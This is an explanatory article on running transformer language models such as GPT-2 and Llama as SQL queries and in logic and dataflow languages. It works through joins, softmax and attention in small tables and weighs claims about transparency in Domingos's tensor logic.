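# Running transformer models as database queries and dataflow programs

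## What a transformer computes and what a query language offers

A transformer is a kind of neural network and the standard design for large language models. It takes a piece of text and scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary, giving higher scores to entries that are more likely to come next. Training produces tables of numbers called weights, and the arithmetic that combines them with the text follows the same steps for every input. Programmers usually run this arithmetic through a neural network library such as PyTorch. But databases can also multiply, add and look up values, and people have written whole transformers in SQL (the common language for querying databases), in logic languages and in dataflow languages. One attraction is that every intermediate number can then be stored in a table and read with ordinary queries.

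### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a trained model, from the input text to the scores for what comes next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is no longer competitive, but its small size makes it a good example. *Run GPT-2 with Keras 3*, zeromodels' page for a later conversion of the model, puts it at 124 million weights. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each piece of text as a vector, or list, of 768 numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B follows broadly the same steps with far bigger tables of numbers. *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), lists it as having 126 layers, 128 heads per layer and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

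The Explain Extended blog post *Happy New Year* runs GPT-2 small inside the PostgreSQL database, taking the prompt "PostgreSQL is great" through the whole model and printing intermediate numbers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an identifying number. This prompt becomes four tokens: "Post" (6307), "greSQL" (47701), " is" (318) and " great" (1049). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens: the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 tokens made by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text, and one token that marks the end of a text.

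The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns. A second table has a row for each position in the text. The model adds the position's vector to the token's vector because word order affects meaning, as in "blue violet" and "violet blue". The position table has only 1,024 rows, so GPT-2 cannot take a prompt longer than 1,024 tokens.

This step produces four vectors, one per token. Each running vector is called a residual stream, and each layer up to the twelfth changes it only by adding to it twice, first from attention and then from a feed-forward layer. Attention and the feed-forward layer both work on a normalised copy of the vector. To make this copy, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

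Attention is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's. From each normalised vector a head computes three shorter ones of 64 numbers, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with its weights. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*; that is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides each result by √64, which is 8. Softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

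```
weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of ( query(i) · key(j) / 8 )
head(i)      = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × value(j)
```

In the first head of the first layer, the weights for "great" are 0.59 on "Post", 0.19 on "greSQL", 0.12 on "is" and 0.10 on "great" itself. "Post" is the first token, so all of its weight is on itself. Programs usually enforce the limit *j* ≤ *i* with a causal mask, which lowers the scores of later tokens so much (by ten billion in the PostgreSQL version) that softmax turns them into zeros. The model runs the 12 heads in parallel, joins their outputs into 768 numbers again, multiplies these by another weight table and adds the result to the residual stream.

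The feed-forward layer handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a fixed curve, and shrinks them back to 768. It holds about two-thirds of the weights in each transformer layer. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, an explainer by a programmer who joined the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, describes the computation one hidden unit at a time. Each unit has a reading vector and a writing vector. It takes the dot product of its reading vector with the token's vector, applies the curve to the result, and adds its writing vector, scaled by the curve's output, to the residual stream. A hidden unit together with its two vectors is called a feed-forward feature, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them. Made of Bugs points out that each feature is trivial and the complexity comes from adding up so many.

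After the twelfth layer the model normalises once more. It then takes the dot product of the last token's vector with every row of the embedding table it used for the input, which gives 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token. After "PostgreSQL is great", the token " for" scores highest at −85.4, followed by a comma at −86.2 and a full stop at −86.7. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and over the five best candidates it gives " for" 48 per cent and the comma 22 per cent.

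To generate more than one token, a program uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the forward pass again, repeating until it reaches a limit or an end-of-text token. The randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from how the program picks tokens, because the forward pass gives the same scores for the same prompt, apart from rounding differences.

The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors of the tokens before it, so recomputing those vectors for each new token is wasteful. Most programs store the earlier keys and values in a key-value cache and compute only the new token's vectors. Explain Extended leaves the cache out for simplicity, although the original GPT-2 code has one.

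### Tables, joins and sums

A relational database stores data in tables. Suppose a grocer has one table of baskets and another of prices, where bread costs 2, milk 1 and apples 3.

| shopper | item | quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | bread | 2 |
| Ana | milk | 3 |
| Ben | bread | 1 |
| Ben | apples | 1 |

Projection picks columns, or computes new ones from them: a list of items without the shoppers, say. A filter picks rows, such as Ana's. Neither tells the grocer what anybody owes, because the quantities and the prices are in different tables. A join solves this by pairing rows of two tables whose chosen columns match. Joining on the item puts the price of bread next to both purchases of bread, and so on down the table. Aggregation then groups the rows and reduces each group to one value, in this case a sum for each shopper:

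```sql
SELECT basket.shopper, SUM(basket.quantity * prices.price) AS total
FROM basket
JOIN prices ON basket.item = prices.item
GROUP BY basket.shopper;
```

Ana owes 7 and Ben owes 5. The query multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, as a dot product does, and matrix multiplication in SQL takes the same form.

Repeating a step also requires a recursive query, which starts from a first row, derives the next row from it, feeds that row back in, and continues until a condition stops it. If Ana has 100 in an account with the grocer and buys the same basket for 7 every week, the first row is week 0 with a balance of 100, and the next is week 1 with a balance of 93. If the query stops at week 12, the last row shows a balance of 16. Explain Extended chains GPT-2's layers in the same way. A counter runs from 0 to 12, and the rows that one layer produces become the input of the next.

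Unlike code in most programming languages, a SQL query describes the rows to return and leaves the method to the database. Tables have no inherent order, but word order matters a great deal to a language model, so a transformer in SQL has to store each token's position in a separate column.

### Why the forward pass fits

A dataflow program is a graph of operations that pass data to one another. Only the flow of data constrains the order in which they run, so an operation can start as soon as its inputs have arrived. Spreadsheets work this way, because the references between formulas determine which cells must be calculated first. The grocer's query is also a small dataflow graph, in which two tables feed a join and the join feeds a sum.

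Many ordinary programs are awkward to write in this style because their next step depends on what they have just computed. A payroll program, for example, runs different instructions if somebody worked overtime. The forward pass of GPT-2 has no such branches. The number of layers is fixed, the length of the prompt determines the number of rows, and the values in those rows never affect which operation comes next. One can therefore draw the entire graph before seeing the prompt, as long as one knows how many tokens it has.

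This regularity comes from the way people train neural networks. Training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which requires functions whose output changes smoothly as the weights change. Explain Extended illustrates the point with an exact lookup, a rule that returns a stored value if the key equals the query and zero otherwise. That rule jumps, so training gets no useful direction from it. Attention can be seen as a smooth stand-in, in which every permitted token contributes something and close matches contribute most. (The blog's author calls the comparison far-fetched and suggests treating it as inspiration for a mathematical trick that works.)

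The PostgreSQL program contains a few conditional expressions. One applies the causal mask. Another writes zero in place of an exponential when the exponent is below −745.13, because PostgreSQL's exponential function fails on such small results. Each only sets the value of a cell, and the same steps follow whatever that value is.

Loops of unpredictable length occur outside the forward pass. The tokenizer merges pairs of fragments until none of the remaining pairs are in its dictionary, and text generation may run until the model produces an end-of-text token. A recursive query can express both loops because its stopping condition can depend on the data, whereas a dataflow graph without loops needs an outside program to call it repeatedly.

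### Three ways to re-express a model

Turning a model into a database or a program can mean quite different things. One is an exact translation, a program in another language that performs the same arithmetic with the same weights. The PostgreSQL version of GPT-2 is an example. It still has all 124 million weights, so it is no simpler than the original, and the weights are just as hard to understand.

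A weight index reorganises a model's weights so that a person can search them by content, with or without running the model. Feed-forward features suit this because each is a natural row in a table, with a reading vector and a writing vector. For example, a search for the features whose writing vectors lie closest to the embedding of " great" would find features that may raise that word's score when they are active. It would not show whether a given prompt activates them, which also depends on all the earlier layers.

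A shorter program is a compact, human-readable program that reproduces a model's behaviour, exactly or approximately. Jurafsky and Martin describe a well-known candidate for a small part of a model, the induction head. This attention mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, so that after "vintage cars … vintage" the word "cars" becomes more likely. The rule fits on one line: after A B … A, predict B. There is evidence that models rely on it. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which Crosbie and Shutova measured how strongly each head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence, then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The models became much worse at learning from examples in the prompt. But in Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, only about 3 per cent of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, so the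 one-line rule leaves most of the model undescribed.

Calling a language model from a database is a separate and more common practice. In *Research Challenges in Relational Database Management Systems for LLM Queries*, Akillioglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested SQL queries that send the text in each row to a model and use the reply to filter or summarise the rows. The model runs in separate software, and the database handles only the model's input and output text. Systems that turn an English question into SQL also keep the model's arithmetic outside the database.

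An exact translation can improve inspectability, meaning how far a person can see, query and alter the steps of a computation. For the four-token prompt, GPT-2 small computes 1,440 attention weights that the mask does not force to zero, and 147,456 hidden-unit outputs. A database could store each of these values as a row. A person could then sort them, trace one back to the numbers that produced it, or change one and rerun the rest of the computation.

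Understanding a transformer means knowing why its steps give the result they do, well enough to predict what it will do with another prompt. Made of Bugs compares this to reverse-engineering a large piece of software without its source code, where one can follow every step and read every value but must still work out what the algorithm is. Part of the difficulty is that the columns have no names. The grocer knows what the price column holds, but nobody assigned a meaning to column 247 of GPT-2's vectors, and Explain Extended doubts that anyone could easily find one afterwards. Made of Bugs suspects that transformers store many more features than they have columns, as directions that span multiple columns. If so, a query on any single column would return a mixture of features, and the column may have no meaning of its own.

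## How each transformer operation becomes a join and a sum

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. GPT-2 multiplies matrices in attention, in the feed-forward layer and when it scores the vocabulary at the end. A database can do all of these multiplications with the kind of query that calculated the grocer's bills. The other operations combine joins and sums differently and also use a few functions that act on one cell at a time.

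### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives a matrix C, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is:

```
c(i, j) = sum over k of a(i, k) × b(k, j)
```

Like token positions, the matrix indices need their own columns. Table A has one row for each number in the matrix, with columns *i*, *k* and *a*. Table B has columns *k*, *j* and *b*. Joining the tables on *k* pairs each number from A with every number from B that it must be multiplied by, and grouping by *i* and *j* collects the products for each entry of C.

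```sql
SELECT A.i, B.j, SUM(A.a * B.b) AS c
FROM A
JOIN B ON A.k = B.k
GROUP BY A.i, B.j;
```

Relational algebra is the notation in which database theorists write queries. It uses ⋈ for a join and γ for grouping with aggregation. Schüle, Neumann and Kemper (2023), in *Training and Inference of Neural Networks in Modern Database Engines*, give the formula for matrix multiplication, which in these column names is:

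```
γ [i, j, sum(a·b)] ( A ⋈ [A.k = B.k] B )
```

Suppose that A holds the vector of a single token, (1, 2, 3, 4), and that B is a weight matrix with the columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). The join produces eight rows:

| i | j | k | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
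| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The sums are 11 for *j* = 1 and 17 for *j* = 2, so the token's new vector is (11, 17). The index *i* is the token's position in the text. A second token would add four rows to A and eight to the join but leave the weight table unchanged.

The database may add the products in any order. *EinDecomp* (2024), which defines joins and aggregations over rows that hold arrays, requires the function that reduces each group to be commutative and associative, as addition is. Floating-point addition is only approximately associative, which is one source of small rounding differences between programs.

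Transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns) only requires renaming the two index columns. Zero entries need no table rows, because a missing row adds nothing to a sum of products. The same join and sum cover Einstein summation, a notation for multiplying arrays along shared indices. Blacher, Klaus and colleagues map this notation onto basic SQL constructs in *Efficient and Portable Einstein Summation in SQL*.

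### Three storage layouts

Storing one number per row is easy to follow but takes up a lot of space. Schüle and colleagues give the example of multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The two inputs and the result take up 24 MB as bare numbers and three times as much in this layout, which stores two indices with each value. The join creates 1,000 rows for every entry of the result, or a billion in total, before the sum reduces them to a million. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that produces a layer's queries, keys and values has 768 rows and 2,304 columns, so even a four-token prompt gives a join of 7,077,888 rows.

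Every row has a fixed cost however little it holds. Yuan, Jankov and colleagues (2020), in *Tensor Relational Algebra for Distributed Machine Learning System Design*, therefore put a piece of the matrix in each row. In this chunk layout, the join matches pieces by their chunk number, and a function multiplies the matching pieces. With chunks of two numbers, the multiplication above needs four joined rows instead of eight:

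| i | j | chunk | piece of A | piece of B | dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | 15 |

```sql
SELECT A.i, B.j, SUM(dot(A.piece, B.piece)) AS c
FROM A
JOIN B ON A.chunk = B.chunk
GROUP BY A.i, B.j;
```

The sums are again 11 and 17. The dot product now does part of the addition, and the aggregation does the rest. The pieces of B have to run down its columns so that they line up with the pieces of A.

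A chunk can also be a rectangular block. Yuan and colleagues cut a 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks and multiply it by itself. The join pairs blocks and multiplies each pair as small matrices, and the aggregation adds the resulting blocks. *Accessible and Portable LLM Inference by Compiling Computational Graphs into SQL* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors instead, because few databases support matrix algebra but many can take dot products. Longer chunks mean fewer rows to scan but more arithmetic in each row, so choosing the chunk size involves a tradeoff.

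Explain Extended uses the largest possible chunk, storing a token's whole vector of 768 numbers in one cell. With only one chunk per vector, the join has no chunk numbers to match and pairs every token with every column of weights. A dot product from pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, does all the adding, and the aggregation that follows only collects the results into a new vector. An earlier version of the program used ordinary arrays, which worked but ran slowly.

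In the array layout, a single cell holds an entire matrix, so one operator can multiply two cells without a join. Schüle and colleagues added such operators to the database engine Umbra. The layout breaks first normal form, the rule that every cell should hold one indivisible value, but it saves memory. When they trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on a small table of flower measurements, each training step used about 10 MiB in the number layout and 1 MiB with arrays.

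The layout also affects how much of the computation a person can inspect. In the number layout, every product in the join can be a row that a person can sort or filter. With chunks, a person can see only partial sums, and with the array layout, only the finished matrix. A database can unpack that matrix into rows, but the products computed inside the operator never become rows. The queries below therefore use the number layout.

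### Addition, normalisation and the activation function

Adding two matrices needs a join on both indices and no aggregation, because each number meets exactly one partner. GPT-2's first step adds token vectors to position vectors. Here `pos` is the token's position and `k` runs over the 768 entries of its vector:

```sql
SELECT p.pos, t.k, t.x + w.x AS x
FROM prompt p
JOIN token_vectors t ON t.token = p.token
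JOIN position_vectors w ON w.pos = p.pos AND w.k = t.k;
```

The additions to the residual stream work the same way, with a join on `pos` and `k`. Most of GPT-2's matrix multiplications also add a bias, a learned constant for each output column. Joining the bias table on the column alone gives every token the same constants. Missing rows are no longer harmless in these additions, because an ordinary join drops a number that has no matching row, when it should add zero and leave the number unchanged. Schüle and colleagues handle gaps in one of their input tables with an outer join, which keeps unmatched rows, and fill the empty cells with zeros.

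Layer normalisation calculates two aggregates for each token, the mean and the variance, and joins them back to the token's 768 rows:

```sql
WITH stats AS (
  SELECT pos, AVG(x) AS mean, VAR_POP(x) AS variance
  FROM stream
  GROUP BY pos
)
SELECT s.pos, s.k,
       (s.x - stats.mean) / SQRT(stats.variance + 1E-5)
         * n.scale + n.shift AS x
FROM stream s
JOIN stats ON stats.pos = s.pos
JOIN norm n ON n.k = s.k;
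```

The constant 1E-5, or 0.00001, prevents division by zero when all the numbers in a vector are equal. Llama 3.1 uses a simpler version, RMS normalisation, which skips the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared value. In SQL it takes one aggregate instead of two.

The activation function, the fixed curve in the feed-forward layer, needs neither a join nor a sum. It replaces each number on its own. GPT-2's curve is GELU, which Explain Extended computes from a standard approximation:

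```sql
SELECT pos, k,
       0.5 * x * (1 + TANH(0.797884560802 * (x + 0.044715 * x * x * x))) AS x
FROM hidden;
```

This turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16.

### Attention

Attention multiplies matrices twice, with softmax in between. Tables `q`, `k` and `v` hold the queries, keys and values, with a column `d` for the 64 entries of each vector. This query runs all the heads of one layer:

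```sql
WITH scores AS (
  SELECT q.head, q.pos AS i, k.pos AS j,
         SUM(q.x * k.x) / SQRT(64) AS s
  FROM q
  JOIN k ON k.head = q.head AND k.d = q.d AND k.pos <= q.pos
  GROUP BY q.head, q.pos, k.pos
),
peaks AS (
  SELECT head, i, MAX(s) AS m FROM scores GROUP BY head, i
),
exps AS (
  SELECT head, i, j, EXP(s - m) AS e
  FROM scores JOIN peaks USING (head, i)
),
totals AS (
  SELECT head, i, SUM(e) AS total FROM exps GROUP BY head, i
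),
weights AS (
  SELECT head, i, j, e / total AS w
  FROM exps JOIN totals USING (head, i)
)
SELECT weights.head, weights.i AS pos, v.d, SUM(weights.w * v.x) AS x
FROM weights
JOIN v ON v.head = weights.head AND v.pos = weights.j
GROUP BY weights.head, weights.i, v.d;
```

The four middle steps compute softmax: find the largest score for each token, subtract it and exponentiate, add up the exponentials, and divide. Subtracting the maximum does not change the weights, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, but it prevents overflow by keeping every exponential at or below 1. Without it, a score of 89 would produce an exponential too large for the usual 32-bit format. The outline queries in Sun and colleagues' paper omit the subtraction, which gives the same weights unless a score is large enough to cause an overflow.

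The causal mask is the join condition `k.pos <= q.pos`. It stops the join from pairing a token with later ones, so those scores are never computed. The output is the same as computing every score and lowering the masked ones before the softmax, but for a full prompt of 1,024 tokens, the join produces 524,800 pairs per head instead of 1,048,576.

Multiple heads need only the extra column `head`, which appears in every join condition and every grouping. The program then puts the 12 short vectors end to end. If the entries of each head are numbered from 0 to 63, entry *d* of head *h* can get the new index 64*h* + *d*, which again amounts to relabelling rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values. Sun and colleagues handle this by changing the join condition on heads to divide the query head's number by four, drop the remainder and match the result with the key head's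 number.

Llama also encodes word order inside attention instead of adding position vectors at the start. It splits each query and key into two halves and treats matching entries as coordinates of a point, which it rotates by an angle that depends on the token's position:

```
new x1 = x1 × cos(angle) − x2 × sin(angle)
new x2 = x1 × sin(angle) + x2 × cos(angle)
```

In the number layout, rotating x1 and x2 takes a join of the table with itself, to bring the two numbers together, and a join with a table of angles. With chunks, the database may first have to unpack the vectors, since the two numbers can be in different places.

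### One attention step in tables

A small example shows the same query at work. It has one head, vectors of two numbers and a text of two tokens. The second token's query is (1, 0). The keys of the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The query table has two rows:

| i | d | query |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The key and value tables have the same index columns, so they fit side by side:

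| j | d | key | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The causal mask lets the second token use both keys. Joining queries and keys on *d* gives:

| i | j | d | query | key | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the products for each *j* gives the dot products, 1 and 0. The vectors have two numbers, so the scaling divides by √2 rather than 8. The next table shows each step of softmax as a column:

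| i | j | dot product | scaled score | maximum | score − maximum | exponential | total | weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 | 1.493 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0.493 | 1.493 | 0.330 |

The weights then meet the values in a join on *j*:

| i | j | d | weight | value | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.670 | 2 | 1.340 |
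| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.670 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.330 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.330 | 4 | 1.321 |

A final sum over *j* gives the head's output for the second token, about (1.34, 1.32):

| i | d | output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.340 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.321 |

### Attention as a soft lookup

An ordinary database lookup would treat the same data differently. It would search for a key equal to (1, 0), find the first token's, and return its value, (2, 0). The second token's value would play no part. GPT-2 does perform one lookup of this kind, when it fetches token vectors by their identifying numbers. Attention returns a weighted average of all the permitted rows, however poorly their keys match the query. Other queries against the same two keys make the difference clearer:

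| query | exact-match lookup | attention |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.34, 1.32) |
| (10, 0) | no rows | (1.998, 0.003) |
| (0, 0) | no rows | (1, 2) |

The query (10, 0) equals neither key, so the exact lookup returns nothing. Attention returns a result close to the first value, because multiplying the query by ten also multiplies the gap between the scores by ten. The query (0, 0) gives both keys the same score, so attention returns the plain average of the values. A trained head can therefore behave almost like an exact lookup on one prompt and blend many tokens on another.

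Explain Extended pictures the smooth version of an exact lookup as a bell curve: a value counts for less the further its key lies from the query. The picture is exact if all the keys have the same length. For vectors of *n* numbers, the bell curve with variance √*n* splits into three factors:

```
exp( −|q − k|² / (2√n) )
  = exp( −|q|² / (2√n) ) × exp( −|k|² / (2√n) ) × exp( q·k / √n )
```

The factor that contains only the query is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. If the keys have equal length, the factor that contains only the key also cancels, leaving the attention weight. In the worked example, the squared distances from the query to the keys are 0 and 2. At these distances the curve gives 1 and 0.493, the same exponentials as in the table.

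Trained keys need not have equal lengths, however. With the query (1, 0), the key (3, 0) gets a scaled score of 2.12, three times the score of the key that equals the query. Attention therefore gives higher scores to long keys that point in the query's direction, even when shorter keys are closer to the query.

### Layers and generation

The queries so far run one layer. To run them 12 times, Explain Extended adds a layer-number column to the weight tables and uses a recursive query that, in each round, selects the weights whose layer number matches its counter. PostgreSQL lets a recursive query refer to its own output only once, but a layer uses its input twice, in the attention calculation and in the addition to the residual stream. The program therefore first copies the rows into a named intermediate table, as Schüle and colleagues also do when they train networks in SQL.

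A recursive query keeps the rows from every round, so its memory use grows as it runs. Schüle and colleagues regard this as a drawback and would like databases to discard rows that later rounds do not need. Keeping the rows is useful for someone inspecting a model, though, because they can read the residual stream after every layer.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a program can write out the queries for each layer instead of using recursion. The compiler by Sun and colleagues, later named TranSQL+, gives each Llama layer its own set of weight tables.

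Generating text requires a loop, because the length of the output isn't known in advance. Blacher, in *Machine Learning, Linear Algebra, and More*, shows how to translate step-by-step programs like this into plain SQL. The key-value cache becomes a table of keys and values with a column for position. In each round of the loop, the program adds the new token's rows to this table and joins only the new token's query with it.

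### Beyond plain relational algebra

The original relational algebra can pick rows and columns, join tables, and take the union or difference of two tables, but it cannot multiply two numbers or add up a column. Even matrix multiplication therefore needs a version extended with arithmetic and aggregation. The original algebra also works on sets, which hold no duplicates. If two products in a sum both equalled 3, a set of products would contain only one 3 and the total would be too low. SQL keeps duplicates by default. A system based on sets can avoid this problem by keeping the index *k* in each row until after the sum, so that no two rows are identical.

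The tensor relational algebra of Yuan and colleagues allows any function on the arrays in its rows, including exponentials and activation functions. But its filter can select rows only by their indices, not by the values in the arrays. That is enough for the forward pass, where the only filter needed is the causal mask, which depends on positions alone.

Normalisation, softmax and GELU need square roots, exponentials and hyperbolic tangents, which PostgreSQL provides as built-in functions that work on one cell at a time. Support for vectors varies more between databases. Sun and colleagues had to use DuckDB's list functions to define some vector operations, such as adding two lists entry by entry.

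Within the forward pass, a program needs to sort only when it packs numbers into vectors, because the entries must be in the right order. In the number layout, the index columns make sorting unnecessary. Outside the forward pass, the tokenizer sorts candidate pairs to find the one with the lowest token number, and text generation sorts the final scores. Schüle and colleagues point out that a query can find the highest-scoring row without sorting, by keeping the row for which no higher score exists.

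## Transformers in logic and dataflow languages, and what theory says about them

Datalog is a logic language that, like SQL, works by joining tables. Its programs are rules that derive new table rows from existing ones. In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) argues that these rules and neural network layers perform the same operation on different kinds of numbers. He proposes a programming language based on this idea and writes a transformer in it.

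### A rule as an Einstein summation

Two Datalog rules define who is an ancestor of whom:

```
Ancestor(x, z) ← Parent(x, z)
Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". By the first rule, parents are ancestors. By the second, the ancestors of a person's parents are also that person's ancestors. To apply the second rule, a database joins the two tables on *y* and keeps the columns *x* and *z*.

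Each table can also be a square array with a row and a column for every person, holding 1 where the relation is true and 0 elsewhere. The second rule then becomes an equation:

```
Ancestor[x, z] = step( Ancestor[x, y] Parent[y, z] )
```

The index *y* does not appear on the left-hand side, so by the Einstein summation convention the program multiplies matching entries and sums over *y*. The step function turns every positive result into 1.

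Suppose Alice has two children, Bob and Carol. Bob's son Dan and Carol's daughter Eve are cousins, and they have a child, Finn. Once the program has found that Alice is an ancestor of both Dan and Eve, the next round connects her to Finn twice:

| x | y | z | Ancestor[x, y] | Parent[y, z] | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dan | Finn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | Eve | Finn | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 2, and the step function reduces it to 1. Datalog gets the same result by discarding duplicate rows, which a dot product would have to keep. Removing the step function and allowing any real numbers, not just 0 and 1, turns the equation into ordinary matrix multiplication. Plain Datalog therefore cannot run a forward pass, but a small extension can.

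### A transformer in a dozen equations

Domingos's transformer has about a dozen equations. These are the main ones, with some indices renamed:

```
EmbX[p, d]         = X(p, t) Emb[t, d]
Stream[0, p, d]    = EmbX[p, d] + PosEnc[p, d]
Query[b, h, p, k]  = WQ[b, h, k, d] Stream[b, p, d]
Comp[b, h, p, p']  = softmax( Query[b, h, p, k] Key[b, h, p', k] / sqrt(Dk) )
Attn[b, h, p, v]   = Comp[b, h, p, p'] Val[b, h, p', v]
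Merge[b, p, m]     = concat( Attn[b, h, p, v] )
Stream[b, p, d]    = lnorm( WS[b, d, m] Merge[b, p, m] + Stream[b, p, d] )
Y[p, t]            = softmax( WO[t, d] Stream[B, p, d] )
```

Here *p* is a position in the text, *t* a token, *d* an entry of the residual stream, *b* a layer and *h* a head. Keys and values have equations like the one for queries. The table X(p, t) has one row per position, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives each token's vector. The feed-forward layer, left out above, is another multiplication followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

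Softmax looks like an exception to the rule that everything is a join, a sum and a function applied to single numbers. Domingos treats it as a convenient abbreviation, and three equations of the basic kind can replace it. If S holds the scaled scores of one head:

```
E[p, p']    = exp( S[p, p'] )
R[p]        = reciprocal( E[p, p'] )
Comp[p, p'] = E[p, p'] R[p]
```

The second equation sums over *p'* before taking the reciprocal, because *p'* is missing on the left.

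The equations follow the original transformer design and would not reproduce GPT-2 without changes. They normalise the residual stream after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises a copy beforehand, and they have no causal mask. In SQL, the join masks forbidden pairs by leaving them out, but in tensor logic a missing score counts as 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight. To add the mask, the program would have to multiply the exponentials, rather than the scores, by a table that holds 1 for permitted pairs and 0 for the rest.

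Logic languages have two standard ways of running such a program. Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds the results to them, and repeats until no new facts appear. For a transformer, this means starting with the prompt and computing every layer in turn. Backward chaining starts from a question and works back to the facts it needs. To find the score of " for" as the next token, the program calls the equation for that score, which calls the equations for the last layer, and so on down to the prompt.

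Both methods give the same score, and backward chaining saves little work. It can skip the other 50,256 scores and, for a four-token prompt, the last layer's feed-forward step for the first three tokens. But attention in the last layer needs keys and values for all four tokens, so every earlier layer has to run in full.

### Are embedded rules transparent and reliable?

Domingos is more hopeful about programs that apply logical rules to vectors. In the simplest case, every object has a random vector of length 1, and the program stores a set of objects as the sum of their vectors. To check whether Alice belongs to the set, it takes the dot product of that sum with her vector. The result is close to 1 if she belongs and close to 0 if not, so the program compares it with ½.

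The typical error is √(N/D) for N objects and vectors of D numbers. With 10 objects and 1,000 numbers, it is 0.1, and wrong answers are very rare. With 100 objects and GPT-2's 768 numbers, it is 0.36, and about one answer in twelve is wrong. Domingos stores whole relations and rules in a similar way.

If the program learns its vectors, similar objects get similar vectors, and a conclusion about one partly carries over to the others. A temperature setting controls how much carries over. Domingos writes that at a low enough temperature, the reasoning is purely deductive and "immune to hallucinations".

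His formula must be fixed before it can do this. It passes each result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that sharpens into a step at zero as the temperature falls. A similarity of 0.1 between two different people would then become 1, as if they were the same person. The program also needs a threshold high enough to separate an object from its near neighbours. Even then, the conclusions would be guaranteed only to follow from the rules and facts, so a false rule would still lead to false conclusions.

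The argument for transparency is that a person can extract any intermediate table while the program runs, but that is also true of a transformer in SQL. The tables in Domingos's examples are readable because somebody named the relations and objects in advance, so a dot product with Alice's vector gives information about Alice. Rewriting GPT-2's attention as tensor equations does not supply such names. Domingos reports no experiments on either claim and does not report running his transformer with trained weights.

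Shah and Zadrozny tested parts of the proposal in *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026). Their first experiment ran the ancestor rule on a biblical genealogy with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent links. It found 33,945 ancestor pairs and stopped after 74 iterations, which took 163 seconds. The pairs included every parent link, another iteration added no more, and nobody was their own ancestor. The number of iterations is plausible, since each one extends the known lines of descent by a generation and the Gospel of Luke lists about 76 generations from Adam to Jesus.

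The equivalence follows from the definitions, and the experiment shows that the code works. The experiment also shows that full arrays waste computation. Multiplying two arrays of this size takes about 7.7 billion products per iteration, and nearly all of them include a zero. A database join would process only the rows that exist.

The second experiment used 490 facts to learn one matrix for "is the capital of" and another for "is located in". Multiplying a capital's vector by both matrices should give its continent, although no training fact linked a capital to its continent. The result was correct for all seven cities in the results table, but seven is a small sample.

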